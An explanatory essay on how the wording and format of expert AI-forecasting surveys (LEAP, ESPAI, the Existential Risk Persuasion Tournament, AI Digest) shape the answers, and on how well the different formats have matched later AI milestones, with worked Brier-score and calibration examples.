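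*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a forum post, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and the announcement, which now said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

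One of the report's authors defended the question in a reply to the post. The institute wants to reward accurate forecasts, and it can do so by using the panel's later choices as the outcome.

The two kinds of answer can have very different spreads. Suppose three experts agree that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 10% will choose it if not. They disagree only about the probability *p* of rapid progress. The share each should expect on average is

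0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.7*p*.

| Probability of rapid progress | Average expected share | Most likely share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 27.5% | 10% |
| 60% | 52% | 80% |

The experts' probabilities are up to 55 percentage points apart. Their forecasts would be 38.5 points apart if they gave the average share and 70 points apart if they gave the most likely share. So the same disagreement about AI could look smaller or larger, depending on how the experts interpreted the question.

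A single share also doesn't show how uncertain the expert is. The expert in the middle row expects a share of either 80% or 10%, with an average of 27.5% and a standard deviation of about 30 points. Another expert who was certain that exactly 27.5% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer.

Reading the average answer as a probability may not have been far off. If the 80% and 10% rates in this example applied to the panel and everyone gave their average expected share, an average answer of 23% would correspond to a 19% probability of rapid progress. But the correction to the report doesn't show which question the panelists thought they were answering, and some may have given their own probability of rapid progress.

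The post also criticises the scenarios. The lowest option, slow progress, already had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The post's author worried that this would anchor panelists to high expectations. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply also mentions framing tests within LEAP, whose results are still to come. Giving a random half of the panel a lower "slow" scenario would show whether the choice of scenarios affects the answers.

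### Percentages or "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it changed how people expressed a probability in a survey about human extinction. The survey accompanied its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from superforecasters and experts on particular risks. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

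In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, says the researchers went back to the same people, whom they had recruited through the online platform Prolific. This time the researchers showed them events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for extinction had previously been 5%, or 1 in 20, so it fell by a factor of 750,000.

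The experiment can't show how much of the fall came from using odds, because the researchers introduced the odds and the examples together. The examples clearly had some influence, because when the researchers removed the lowest ones in later work, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says this could mean that they judge small probabilities badly, or that they were trying to say the risk is very low.

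Examples can also push answers up. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the roughly 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as correct. One person's guess proves little, but researchers know the true figures for questions like this, so they can use such questions to find out which method gives better answers.

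Percentages may also seem smaller than equivalent odds. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20 people". Someone who wants to express a slight risk might be comfortable with 5% but choose a much larger X when answering "1 in X". But this finding is about how people read risks, and the effect seems far too weak to explain a factor of 750,000 by itself.

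Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that AI researchers' 5% answers shouldn't be read as tiny probabilities. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also give answers well above 5%, which are hard to read as tiny probabilities. And if exposure to other rare events lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI should give lower numbers, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher. Grace knows of only one experiment that found such exposure lowers estimates.

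Answers to ESPAI's extinction questions varied little with the description of the event. The 2023 survey had four versions of the question, which differed in whether they mentioned a loss of human control, set a limit of 100 years or asked more broadly about "extremely bad outcomes". The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. All four used percentages, so they don't test the effect of using odds.

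At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the "1 in X" question on superforecasters or experts. The experiment also measured small probabilities by a fixed date, so it doesn't show that asking for odds would change when people expect AI to reach a milestone. The closest case in ESPAI is the fixed-year question about FAOL, where the median chance within 10 years was 0%. Asking for odds there might separate researchers who mean 1 in 200 from those who mean 1 in a million, but such small differences would hardly affect the average curve.

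## Which formats have come closer to what happened?

To compare the two formats fairly, an analyst needs forecasts in both formats from similar people, for the same events with known outcomes. A single overall score can't separate a misplaced centre from a wrong width, but the analyst can do so by noting the percentile of the forecaster's curve at which each outcome fell. If AI keeps reaching milestones at around the 20th percentile, the forecasts are too late. If outcomes cluster at both ends of the curves, the curves are too narrow, and if nearly all of them fall close to the medians, the curves are too wide.

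The 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 round of ESPAI come closest to testing which formats were more accurate, because the survey randomly assigned researchers to each format and AI can now do many of the tasks.

### A score for one format

Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, against only the median fixed-probability answers. The survey called a task feasible if a leading lab could do it in less than a year, so he allowed a year for the work and compared what labs had made public by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had achieved 10 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, while the researchers' answers implied about 9.

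Levermore gave each task the last probability whose date had passed. For example, a task given a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 counted as 10% likely because only the first date had passed. His Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score worsened to 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) when he moved every date 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 when he moved every date closer by the same factor. He takes this as slight evidence that the researchers' timing was about right.

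Much of that evidence depends on the rounding. Thirteen tasks had a 10% date of exactly 5 years, just inside the cut-off. Moving that date to 7.5 years puts it outside the cut-off, and the published scores for the later dates are consistent with giving such tasks a probability of zero. Drawing straight lines between the median answers avoids these jumps and gives scores of 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.23 for dates 1.5 times later and 0.25 for dates 1.5 times sooner. The gap between formats for HLMI in the same survey was a factor of about 1.4, so a score taken in 2023 could hardly have detected a difference of that size.

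The ruling on a single task can matter more. In the version that Rethink Priorities posted on a forum, Levermore says he changed his mind about two tasks: playing the computer game Starcraft and explaining a game-playing machine's moves. This raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The Starcraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome, so the whole change came from the other task.

The score is also weak evidence of whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI actually met, would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known that share in advance. Shuffling the researchers' dates among the tasks gives a worse score, about 0.27 on average under Levermore's rounding and 0.31 in the one shuffle he tried.

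Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes another check of the same 32 tasks. That check used the median dates and found the overall picture "just right", but medians alone can't show whether the ranges around them were the right width.

### Both formats at the ten-year mark

Levermore left out the fixed-year answers because the earliest date they covered, 10 years after the survey, had not yet arrived. That date passed in mid-2026, and nobody seems to have published an updated scoring.

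In the medians from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fixed-probability group put its 10%, 50% or 90% date at exactly 10 years for 24 of the 32 tasks, so the two groups' probabilities for that date can be compared without fitting a curve. For the other eight tasks, the missing probabilities can be estimated with straight lines. Adding up the probabilities gives the number of tasks each group expected AI to be able to do by mid-2026, about 18 with fixed probabilities and about 13 with fixed years.

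Three tasks show what is at stake.

| Task | Chance by mid-2026, fixed probabilities | Chance by mid-2026, fixed years | Outcome | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | about 65% | 25% | Met | 0.12 and 0.56 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | about 7% | 5% | Met | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 90% | 55% | If unmet | 0.81 and 0.30 |

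Levermore counted the essay as unmet in early 2023, but by 2026 chatbots could plainly write one. It is nearly as clear that AI could do the Putnam task by then, since AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and the mathematics results of 2026 went far beyond contest problems. Both groups were badly wrong about the Putnam task, and the question format made almost no difference.

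Whether a lab could have built the laundry robot in time is a matter of judgment, and the answer could outweigh the essay result. If no lab could have, the fixed-probability group loses 0.51 more than the fixed-year group on the laundry task, which more than offsets its 0.44 advantage on the essay.

A fair comparison has to score all 32 tasks, because scoring only those that AI has clearly met always favors higher probabilities, and someone who gave 100% to everything would get a perfect score. On the ten tasks that Levermore had already counted as met, the fixed-probability answers for 2026 score about 0.15 and the fixed-year answers 0.26, where lower is better. If AI can now do about eight or more of the other 22, the fixed-probability answers score better overall; otherwise, the fixed-year answers do. The exact number depends on which tasks they are.

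Judging whether these forecasts came true won't be simple. One forecaster had predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster describes deciding by the summer that this prediction had "clearly fallen", then finding the case more ambiguous on a closer look. The 2016 survey includes a very similar task.

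### Forecasts that events have tested since

More recent forecasts have clearer outcomes, but each question came in only one format. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by the website AI Digest that 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents gave a single number for each question, such as the best score any AI would have on a benchmark by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median answers with the results.

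| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
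| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

No outcome can fall inside or outside a range here, because the questions didn't ask for one.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was nearly perfect partly because many respondents had seen a result that earlier ones had not. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. Binksmith and colleagues report that this was higher than the median forecast from people who had answered before the announcement.

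The same survey asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, so the median answers have an average squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But in May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the third question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its categories. Without that question, the average squared error is 0.14.

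Percentile forecasts can be tested more fully. The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the date of advanced AI, as Hadshar describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group gave for four AI outcomes.

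| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are chances of a result at least that good or that early, an outcome given less than a 25% chance lies outside the group's central 50% range, and one given less than a 5% chance lies outside its central 90% range. All four outcomes fall inside the experts' 90% range, but only QuALITY is well inside their 50% range. For the superforecasters, all four fall outside the 50% range, and the Olympiad result also falls outside the 90% range. These are group figures, so they don't show how often individual forecasters' ranges contained the outcome.

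The tournament also used fixed years, asking for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The percentile question was about a different event, so even when both outcomes are known, comparing the forecasts won't isolate the effect of the format.

LEAP's forecasts are newer, but some already look out of date. Murphy and colleagues report that, when asked for percentiles, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, and 23% of experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* shows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leading on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026. According to an article that month by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which is harder than the three tiers in the forecast, so it would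 almost certainly score above 90% on those. That would put it above the middle half of the experts' central forecasts, four years before the deadline. A typical expert's own middle range would include the result only if its upper quartile was above 90%.

LEAP instead fixed the years and asked experts for probabilities when it covered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and a quarter gave more than 81%, which shows how much they disagreed but doesn't give a range for the date. Aigazine reports that the chance by 2030 was 20%.

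The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had given their forecasts about 14 months earlier, in August and September 2025. If the yearly chance were constant, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 would imply only about a 5% chance of this happening so soon. The squared error is 0.64 for the 2030 forecast and 0.16 for the 2040 one, although both are scored against the same unexpected event.

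In spring 2026, LEAP also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that AI was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. By 8 May, the evaluation group METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, exceeding the public's forecast before the survey closed.

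### An early forecast in a fast field

In most of these misses, AI progressed faster than forecasters expected. In such a period, any format that produces earlier dates will tend to score better, even if it does so for a bad reason. If researchers given fixed probabilities name early dates because they count up from zero and stop too soon, that mistake would improve their scores when progress is fast.

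By contrast, the tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but machines captured only 0.01 million. A format that made everyone expect faster progress would have improved the AI forecasts and made the climate ones worse. Someone who saw only the AI results might conclude that this format was better calibrated.

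AI forecasts can also predict progress too early. The AI 2027 scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The AI Digest respondents also predicted too high a score on this benchmark.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues could help show whether a format did better because of how it asked the question or only because it produced earlier forecasts. In that survey, fixed-year questions about narrow tasks usually produced the earlier forecasts, and their five-year date passed in 2024. If fixed probabilities did better on the 2016 tasks and fixed years did better on the 2019 tasks, the obvious explanation would be that earlier forecasts were more accurate both times. If fixed probabilities did better in both surveys, there would be stronger evidence that the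 format itself helped.

### Many milestones, few independent tests

AI milestones tend to be reached at around the same time, because a better general model writes better code, essays and proofs. A long list of milestones therefore provides less independent evidence than its length suggests. Epoch AI found that scores on its five benchmarks were strongly related and suggests that they may reflect one underlying "capability" factor.

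The superforecasters' four probabilities show how much this matters. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000, which would be devastating for their calibration. If a single factor drove all four, so that any world with an Olympiad gold by 2025 also had the three high scores, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a poor result, but a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes have one. For the domain experts the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

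Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent cases *n* related ones are worth when estimating an average:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen here only as an illustration, the 32 ESPAI tasks are worth about three independent ones. Even at 0.1 they are worth only about eight. Adding more benchmarks from the same few years barely helps. Outcomes from different periods, or from fields that don't depend on the same models, would help more.

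Correlation is less of a problem when comparing two formats on the same tasks, because the same surprise affects both. But if one format gives earlier dates on nearly every task, which format looks more accurate again depends on whether AI progress in those years was fast or slow.

### What the outcomes say about width

Even when the exact arrival date is known, very different forecasts can get the same score. Suppose an event happens in year 10. One forecaster's bell curve is centred on year 7 with a standard deviation of 2 years, and another's is centred on year 13 with a standard deviation of 6 years. Both forecasts have a continuous ranked probability score of 1.99 years. Both 90% ranges also contain the event, with the first running from about year 3.7 to 10.3 and the second from about year 3.1 to 22.9.

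If the event had come in year 9, the narrow early forecast would have scored 1.2 and the other 2.4, where lower is better. In year 11, the scores would have been 2.9 and 1.7. The event fell at the 93rd percentile of the narrow forecast and the 31st of the other, which is more informative than the scores. But one percentile from each forecaster is far too little to show whether either usually gives ranges of the right width.

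A yes-or-no check at one date provides even less information. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 11 years and a 10th to 90th percentile range of about 9 to 14, while another has a median of 20 years and a range of about 4 to 109. Both can give a 30% chance that the event happens by year 10, and they would then get the same Brier score whatever happens. Levermore's check was of this kind, so it can give only an indirect hint about width.

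There is weak evidence that the fixed-probability curves were too narrow. Twenty tasks had a probability between 10% and 49% at the cut-off. Based on straight lines between the answers, AI should have met about four of them, but it met six. It should have met about five of the eight tasks with higher probabilities, but it met four. The researchers' probabilities were therefore a little too extreme at both ends. Doubling the width of every curve, measured as a ratio, while keeping its median would improve the score from 0.22 to about 0.20, a smaller change than the effect of Levermore's changed ruling on one task.

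The late ends of the ranges will provide a more direct test. By mid-2026, nine of the 32 tasks had passed the median date that experts in the fixed-probability format gave for a 90% chance, so AI should be able to do about eight of them. Levermore counted four of the nine as met in 2023. The other five are telephone banking, Starcraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and laundry. If AI still can't do two or more of these five, that would suggest the late dates were too early, though nine related tasks are weak evidence.

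The fixed-year answers can't yet be tested the same way, because Angry Birds was the only task with a median of 90% or more at 10 years. Seven tasks reach that level at the form's next date, in 2036.
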